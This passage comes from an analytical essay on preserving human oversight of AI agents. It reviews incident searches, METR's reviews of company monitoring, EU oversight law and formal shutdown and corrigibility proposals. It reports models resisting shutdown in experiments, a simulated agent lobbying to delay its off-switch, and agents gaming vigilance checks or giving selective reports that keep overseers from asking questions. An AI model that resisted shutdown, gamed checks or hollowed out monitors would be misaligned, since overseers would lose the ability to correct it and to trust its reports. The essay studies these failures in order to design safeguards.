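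Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The new search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

The four known incidents served as seeded faults, though nobody had planted them. By the formula above, catching all four only puts an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate. Even that bound may be too low, because the people who designed the second search already knew what the four incidents looked like. The large number of transcripts suggests good coverage but doesn't show how well Claude recognised incidents. To measure that, Anthropic could have planted altered transcripts of many different kinds.

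### What outside reviewers found

An outside reviewer can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they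 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but they did not conclude that oversight worked. If the risk is low because of the model's limited capabilities, a more capable model could raise it even if every monitor and procedure stayed the same. An auditor who recorded only that "METR agreed" would miss this possibility.

METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence too weak to establish this. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own evaluations of the model.

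METR has also tested oversight directly. In three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, it found several new vulnerabilities in how the company monitored its own agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). Collins (2026) reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* that OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated that claim.

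Reviewers' access and freedom to publish vary between reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all their conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced much closer access for six METR staff. They would have company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over what they published (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, who publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information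 and ask for delays.

Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily mean that the public sees more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive private data and could freely publish their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. It redacted nothing from the lightweight review, which contained fewer secrets.

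METR was at least free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also shows that a reviewer with close access can still disagree with the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who can't see the evidence have to take more on trust, but they can still see where the reviewer and the company disagree.

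### What the law accepts as real oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override or reverse them, and halt the system safely. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

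The EU has postponed these obligations to December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They won't cover every agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, while a finance and accounting agent is high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. By that reasoning, the wholesale firm's ordering agent would probably fall outside Article 14, even though it could ruin the firm.

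To show compliance, a provider has to document its oversight measures and explain them in the instructions for use. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum time to stop the system. Technical standards could add such detail, but in April 2026 the standard covering human oversight was still a confidential working draft, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements, regardless of their documentation.

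Data protection law already distinguishes real human involvement from token involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each decision. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data.

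The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this distinction to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and argued that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court also found that Ola had made automated decisions about its drivers, including deductions from their pay.

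These rulings put pressure on companies to produce evidence of how people reviewed a decision, not just a record with an employee's name on it. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. So scoring can count as an automated decision even when a person acts last, if the score largely determines what that person does.

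Judged by the data protection guidelines, the wholesale firm's duty manager would have the authority to refuse an order and perhaps the competence, but would probably lack the relevant data, because the monitor reports only how many orders the agent placed and how quickly. The GDPR wouldn't apply to most of those orders, because they aren't decisions about people. It might apply if the agent began cutting off self-employed drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud.

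Even a reviewer with authority, training and a complete file may miss most wrong decisions. The rate at which reviewers overrule a system can mislead both courts and auditors, though companies sometimes cite it as evidence of oversight. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who reverses five in a hundred at random looks more independent than one who reverses only the wrong one. To tell the two reviewers apart, the company would need to know which decisions were wrong, either by having someone else re-examine a sample or by planting some wrong decisions itself. Neither Article 14 nor the data protection guidelines expressly require such checks.

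## How the duty to preserve oversight can be written

To prevent hollow compliance, a duty to preserve oversight has to protect monitors that can distinguish harmful conduct from harmless conduct, a shutdown switch that people can use without unacceptable losses, and an overseer who is free to use it. Most existing proposals come from research on shutdown. They focus on the switch and often assume that the other conditions are met.

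### Lists of required and forbidden acts

The simplest way to write the duty is as a list of rules. The wholesale firm's list might require the agent to keep the monitor running 99.9% of the time and to answer the switch's test signal within five seconds. It might also forbid it to delete logs or place large orders without approval. Two auditors with the same records would usually agree on whether the agent had complied.

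A clear instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

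Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that to comply, the models should keep requesting problems. These models are now old, and the experiments tested a single visible act, so they don't show that a clear instruction would make an agent maintain a monitor well.

A list also protects only what its writers thought of. The firm's list omits what the alerts contain, which smaller programs the switch reaches and how much harm an outage would do. Heavier penalties for breaking the listed rules wouldn't fill those gaps. The rules can conflict, too. If old logs fill the monitor's disk, the agent can't both keep the monitor running and leave the logs alone, so it needs a ranking of the rules or a person to ask.

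The firm could improve the list by naming results instead of acts. For example, it could require that the monitor flag 90% of deliberately planted faults, that nothing the agent started keep running after a stop, and that the firm be able to pay wages through a three-day outage. An auditor can test all three, though the agent might still neglect kinds of faults that nobody has planted.

### Indifference to shutdown

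Indifference methods change what the agent gains from being shut down. R_N is the agent's normal reward, and R_S is its reward for shutting down properly. As before, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and H = 1 means that the human lets the agent continue. The agent follows policy π₁ before the human decides and policy π₂ afterwards.

Utility indifference has three steps:

1. For each π₁, find the best π₂, the one that maximises E[H × R_N + (1 − H) × R_S].
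2. Assuming that the agent will follow this π₂, calculate the compensation f(π₁) = E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0].
3. Choose the π₁ and π₂ that maximise E[H × R_N + (1 − H) × (R_S + f(π₁))].

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates why the agent should calculate this balancing compensation automatically. In a simulated factory, an agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1. The agent diverts some of its capacity to lobbying people to delay the press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press, so a designer who set this number in advance would have to get it exactly right.

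Carey and Everitt prove in their Proposition 16 that utility indifference can produce an agent that satisfies vigilance, caution and the weaker version of obedience, which covers only requests that the human actually makes. The proof assumes that

- pursuing the normal reward leaves the human vigilant,
- the agent remains able to obey, whatever it did earlier in pursuit of that reward,
- under every policy, the human might ask the agent to stop and might let it continue, and
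- every policy open to the agent satisfies caution.

The proof therefore assumes that the overseer is free and that an outage is tolerable. By leaving out the halt command, the building-site agent violated the assumption that it would remain able to obey.

Causal indifference drops that assumption. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

which makes it prepare for both decisions. Carey and Everitt set R_S to −k if the agent keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. On the building site, software that ignores the button now scores 100 − k, and software that obeys it scores 99.99. Any k above 0.01 is enough to make the agent include the halt command.

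Their Proposition 17 states that some value of k produces full obedience, vigilance and caution. It assumes that an obedient policy exists and that the best policies keep the human vigilant and satisfy caution once k is large enough. Causal indifference thus gives the agent a reason to extend its switch to new programs, but no reason to keep a monitor informative. An indifferent agent can still undermine vigilance as a side effect of pursuing its normal reward.

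Holtman's own design, a safety layer added to the agent's reward, also gives the agent a reason to protect key parts of that layer. The design provably meets five formal requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent, and a sixth that Holtman added. Holtman later found a case in which an agent met all six requirements and was still less corrigible than people would like. So meeting a mathematical specification, like completing a checklist, may not fully achieve its purpose.

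### Vigilance and caution as constraints

Carey and Everitt's own method, constrained optimisation, requires the three conditions directly. The agent maximises its expected reward, E[R], but may choose only among policies that are obedient and cautious and that keep the human vigilant with probability one.

If any policy satisfies these constraints, the method returns one that does (Proposition 19). This guarantee follows immediately from the definitions and doesn't depend on a reward that happens to keep the human vigilant.

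The constraints are hard to calculate because vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true values. A designer who knew U could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions from the human. People want an agent they can correct because their account of U may be wrong, and any mistake in that account would carry over into the constraints.

Carey and Everitt suggest ways to get close without knowing U. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. Designers could approximate caution by favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible.

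Approximations can reintroduce hollow compliance. Imagine that the firm judges the duty manager's vigilance by whether the manager answers every request.

| How the agent asks for approval | Is the manager vigilant? | Does the manager answer every request? | Orders placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detailed requests a day | Yes | Yes | 90 |
| Two hundred brief requests a day | No | Yes | 100 |
| No requests | No | No | 110 |

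The agent chooses two hundred brief requests, which is the most productive option that passes. Whenever weaker oversight leaves more time for orders, a maximising agent tends to choose policies that the estimate wrongly accepts.

Even exact constraints would not protect the monitor, because an overseer can count as vigilant even when the monitor always shows a green light. A designer could add a constraint that the monitor must flag harmful seeded faults much more often than harmless requests. The firm would then have to agree only on which faults were harmful, a much smaller task than writing down everything it values.

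Alternatively, the agent could learn U from people while acting on its best estimate of it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown this way, as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to preserve people's ability to correct it, because it can learn what they want from their corrections. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a loss to an agent whatever its goal, accepts this reasoning as the strongest reply to its argument.

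The incentive weakens as the agent becomes confident that it knows what people want. Carey and Everitt cite work showing that such agents may ignore instructions when the people giving them are not fully rational, or when the agents start with inaccurate beliefs about what people value. The incentive is weakest when an agent is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to correct it.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

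Nayebi divides the agent's reward into five scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent gains 1 for waiting for approval and loses 1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that the off-switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness: it gains 1 if every sentence it tells the human is true, and otherwise loses 1.
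4. Low impact: it loses points for changing a varied set of other measures, such as whether its own values are intact.
5. Usefulness: it scores between −B and B for its ordinary task.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can pay for a breach of the safety objectives. Take B = 1 and suppose that an irreversible action scores at most −0.5 on low impact. The required gaps are

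α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅, and

α₄ > (2B / 0.5) × α₅.

Weights of 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three. Nayebi proves that when all three hold, the best policy in a single round always waits for approval, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and is as useful as it can be within those limits. Nayebi also extends an approximate form of this guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, but has to assume a vigilant overseer and a safe shutdown to show that people benefit.

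The switch objective has an awkward consequence for repairs. Its formula is

U₂ = −|p₀ − p₁|,

where p₀ is the chance that the switch works if the agent does nothing, and p₁ is the chance after its action. Suppose the switch is failing and has only a 20% chance of working. A repair that raises the chance to 95% scores −0.75, while an agent that leaves the switch alone scores a perfect 0.

Nayebi wanted the objective to preserve access to the switch without encouraging the agent to maximise that access. His separate definition of corrigibility over many rounds is weaker. It forbids only actions that increase the expected loss of control compared with doing nothing, so it permits the repair without requiring it.

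A designer could instead penalize any shortfall from a fixed standard, for example with −max(0, 0.95 − p₁). The repair would then score 0 and inaction −0.75, and the agent would gain nothing by raising p₁ above 0.95. But the agent or its developers would still have to estimate p₁.

If they learn it from an indicator, the guarantee can disappear. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible:

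P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error).

With the weights above, C is about 2.5. If the planning error is 0 and the model error is 0.0025, the bound is about 2.5%. Now suppose the firm trains the switch objective on whether the switch responds to a test signal. If the switch responds but the agent's smaller programs keep running, the learned score could be 0 when the true score is −1. Multiplying that difference by the weight of 8 gives a model error of at least 8. The bound then becomes about 81, which no longer rules anything out because a probability can't exceed 1.

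A single situation of this kind is enough to lose the guarantee, because the theorem uses the largest error in any situation. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which could stay tiny if such situations were rare. An agent that gains usefulness by creating more programs would have a reason to enter these situations, though losing the guarantee doesn't mean that the agent will fail.

In the 2025 version, Nayebi acknowledges that the framework makes the risk of reward hacking depend on the quality of the evaluations. He calls the framework implementable and proposes ways to estimate each objective in language models, such as using fact-checking to estimate truthfulness. In the 2026 version, he describes a formal solution but says it is not turnkey for current language models.

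An agent can also have some influence on people while meeting the truthfulness objective. According to Nayebi, the low-impact objective blocks true statements that steer people towards irreversible outcomes. But a selective report whose only effect was to stop the duty manager from asking questions might satisfy both objectives.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms, in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an agent with no separate task goal. Its overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. It would order stock, for example, only because those people had asked it to.

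The argument is that an agent with two goals may sacrifice one to protect the other. If it wants both to make a profit and to be correctable, it has a reason to resist any correction that would reduce profit. An agent that wants only to be correctable has no such reason, and if its training left it slightly flawed, it would want people to find and fix the flaw.

This is the broadest of the proposals. An agent with this goal would keep alerts informative, extend the switch to its smaller programs, and tell the firm that the duty manager had stopped reading. The agent would also serve whoever controlled it, including people with terrible plans, so the proposal depends on a trustworthy overseer.

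Empowering somebody is also hard to define exactly. One proposed formula used a set of values to compare two outcomes, one where the person's request expressed those values and one where it expressed others. A larger difference counted as more power. But an agent could increase the difference by making the second outcome worse. Its best strategy was to carry out requests that didn't match what the person really valued, and to ruin the world when they did match. People mostly ask for what they want, so in ordinary use this strategy would usually ruin the world.

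Supporters of the approach have also become less confident that developers could reach the goal by fixing faults one at a time. An engineer who stops an engine from making a strange noise may not have fixed the cause, and usually finds out by running the engine. Training may likewise remove every visible sign that an agent resists correction but leave the cause in place, which would produce hollow compliance. Developers can't safely check for this by deploying a very powerful agent. In an October 2025 interview summarised by Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal.

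### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, either by preventing people from pressing the button or by causing it to be pressed. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. One way to avoid this is to build an agent that has no preference about whether the button is pressed.

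Indifference is a fragile way to achieve this, because a small bonus to either option creates a preference for it. A person who is indifferent between two identical cans of soup will take whichever is a penny cheaper. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, where a small bonus doesn't create a preference. Somebody torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician would probably still be torn if the nursing job paid a pound more.

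*The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's companion proposal for an agent that has incomplete preferences and is neutral about how long it runs. Such an agent can prefer one way of spending a day or a month to another, but it has no preference between running for a day and running for a month. Preventing a shutdown would only make it run longer, so it has no reason to try.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. An agent could lengthen the game by pressing a button. The training rewarded agents for choosing at random among the available lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible within whichever length they got. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

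Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent give up reward. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 2, an ordinary agent collects 2, while a neutral one, choosing each equally often, averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and still doesn't prefer the long game. The objection is strongest when running for longer is harmless. The neutrality is meant for agents that might disable an off-switch to run for longer.

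The same neutrality removes a reason to repair the switch. Suppose a repair takes as long as placing one order. The agent would then place 9 orders instead of 10 in a day-long run, and 299 instead of 300 in a month-long run. It does worse at either length if it makes the repair, and it gives no weight to the benefit, which is that people can choose when the run ends. An agent that avoids options that are worse at every length would leave the switch broken.

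Thornley points out that this notion of being "shutdownable" is narrower than Soares and colleagues' corrigibility, which also requires repairs. Thorstad explicitly sets aside honesty, repair and the preservation of people's ability to intervene. That is reasonable for Thorstad's question of whether the difficulty of shutting down AI systems supports arguments about existential risk. Solving the narrower problem of shutdown could still do almost nothing to prevent hollow compliance.

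Thornley also requires that the agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. A duty to report could conflict with this requirement, because a report that the monitor has stopped working may well lead the firm to shut the agent down. Thorstad drops the requirement, arguing that an agent might rightly encourage people to stop it before a catastrophe. A duty to preserve oversight needs to at least exempt honest reports from the requirement.

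| Way of writing the duty | Informative monitors | Usable switch | Free overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of acts | Only what it names | Only what it names | Only what it names |
| Utility indifference | Not covered | Agent needn't maintain it; affordable outage assumed | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Not covered | Agent extends it to new programs; affordable outage assumed | Assumed |
| Constrained optimisation | Not covered | Covered if someone can calculate caution | Covered if someone can calculate vigilance |
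| Ranked objectives | Truthful messages, but no duty to repair monitors | Agent leaves it as it is; affordable outage assumed | Vigilance assumed |
| Single goal of corrigibility | Covered in intention | Covered in intention | Covered in intention |
| Incomplete preferences | Not covered | No reason to resist it or repair it | No reason to discourage a shutdown, but side effects remain |

### What developers ask of their models

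The rules that developers publish for deployed models include both acts to avoid and purposes to serve. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, names acts such as hiding from legitimate monitoring or secretly withholding effort on a task. It also states purposes, including that Claude should not undermine people's ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems, and that it should keep its autonomous work legible to people.

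Under the constitution, Claude also has a duty to tell the relevant people about rogue behaviour it notices in itself or other AI systems, even if nobody asks, and to be open about features of a situation that matter for safety. It has no general duty to repair a failing monitor.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, relies more on limits. A model should not adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. When it works autonomously, it should stay within an agreed scope that includes a point at which it must stop or seek fresh approval. It should not extend that limit itself. It should also control its side effects and tell people about them. The Model Spec also has no general duty to repair monitors, but a firm could assign that work under either document.

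Neither document clearly covers what happened at the wholesale firm. The agent stayed within its scope, and an authorised repair that restores the monitor but drops order descriptions isn't obviously rogue behaviour. Anthropic's openness clause would apply if the agent realised that the loss mattered. A more specific rule would require the agent to report any repair that leaves the monitor recording less than before. Such a rule would probably help, since OpenAI's extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced how often its models failed to mention obstacles.

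### Purpose or checkability

The firm could simply tell its agent to keep the duty manager able to notice and stop a ruinous order. That instruction covers the vague alerts, the smaller programs, the stranded lorries and problems nobody has thought of yet. But it also lets the agent decide what good oversight is. The agent might shorten its reports to help people make better choices or to get fewer questions. An auditor who saw only the shorter reports couldn't tell which reason the agent had.

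Which duty works better depends on how good the agent's judgement is. Suppose 100 things go wrong with oversight in a year and the firm's list covers 80 of them. An agent that follows the list perfectly fixes 80. An agent that follows the purpose fixes 90 if it judges correctly 90% of the time, but only 70 if it judges correctly 70% of the time. An agent that follows the list and judges the other 20 cases correctly 90% of the time fixes 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 98.

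The combination looks best, but the auditor can check only the 80. If the agent had poor judgement or preferred weak oversight, the firm might not find out about the other 20 for a long time. The list still limits the damage, and it works best as a minimum that the agent's judgement can add to but not override.

A purpose-based duty can also lead the agent to resist its owners. If the firm decides to retire an old monitor, an agent with a strong duty to preserve oversight might treat the order as an attack. But an agent that obeys every such order could suggest the change itself and let a tired duty manager approve it. The duty therefore has to specify who may reduce oversight. The firm might require agreement from two people who don't rely on the agent for information about the monitor.

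The duty also needs a limit on effort, to prevent the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises a similar worry about an agent whose goal is to have its shutdown button pressed. If the press didn't shut it down, the agent might gather resources to make sure the press had happened, or press the button many times.

Suppose a switch has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cost the firm 100. Each check costs 1 and halves the chance that a fault remains. The first three checks are worth 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to the firm, but a fourth is worth only about 0.6, so a sensible agent stops after three. If keeping the switch working outranked everything else, the agent would never stop, because every further check removes a little more doubt.

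Causal indifference carries the same risk when k is very large. With k at 1,000,000, the agent would give up 10 units of normal reward to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance that it failed to shut down. The firm could instead set a reliability standard and a maintenance budget, and require approval to exceed the budget. The agent might then spend the budget on the easiest checks, so someone else should choose some of them.

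### Separating maintenance from certification

The firm can split the duty between the agent and a separate party. The agent could carry out repairs while the other party decides whether oversight works, plants test faults and runs the shutdown drills. If that party catches half of the remaining cosmetic repairs at each quarterly inspection, only one in sixteen goes undetected for a year. If the agent certified its own work, they might all go undetected.

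The certifier also needs information that the agent can't alter. Nayebi suggests that "held-out monitors" could estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. At the wholesale firm, an engineer could maintain a small program on a separate server that collects order details directly from suppliers. The agent wouldn't need to know how the program worked, so it would learn less about which failures people could detect.

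Complete separation isn't possible, because only the agent can provide some facts about its work. It may have the only full list of the programs it has started, so it should still have to report each new one. The certifier could then compare those reports with what keeps running after a drill.

If the certifier is another AI model, it may share the agent's biases. This may have happened with the Claude judges that mislabelled a Claude model's refusals. Using a certifier from another developer, or having a person re-examine a sample, would make shared errors less likely. The certifier also needs a reason to report failure, which it may lack if the manager who wants the agent to keep running pays for the inspection.

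A certificate should also expire. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, but that checking a limited number of future steps is feasible. The wholesale firm should run a new inspection, without waiting for the end of the quarter, whenever a repair changes what the monitor records or the firm adds a program the switch must reach.
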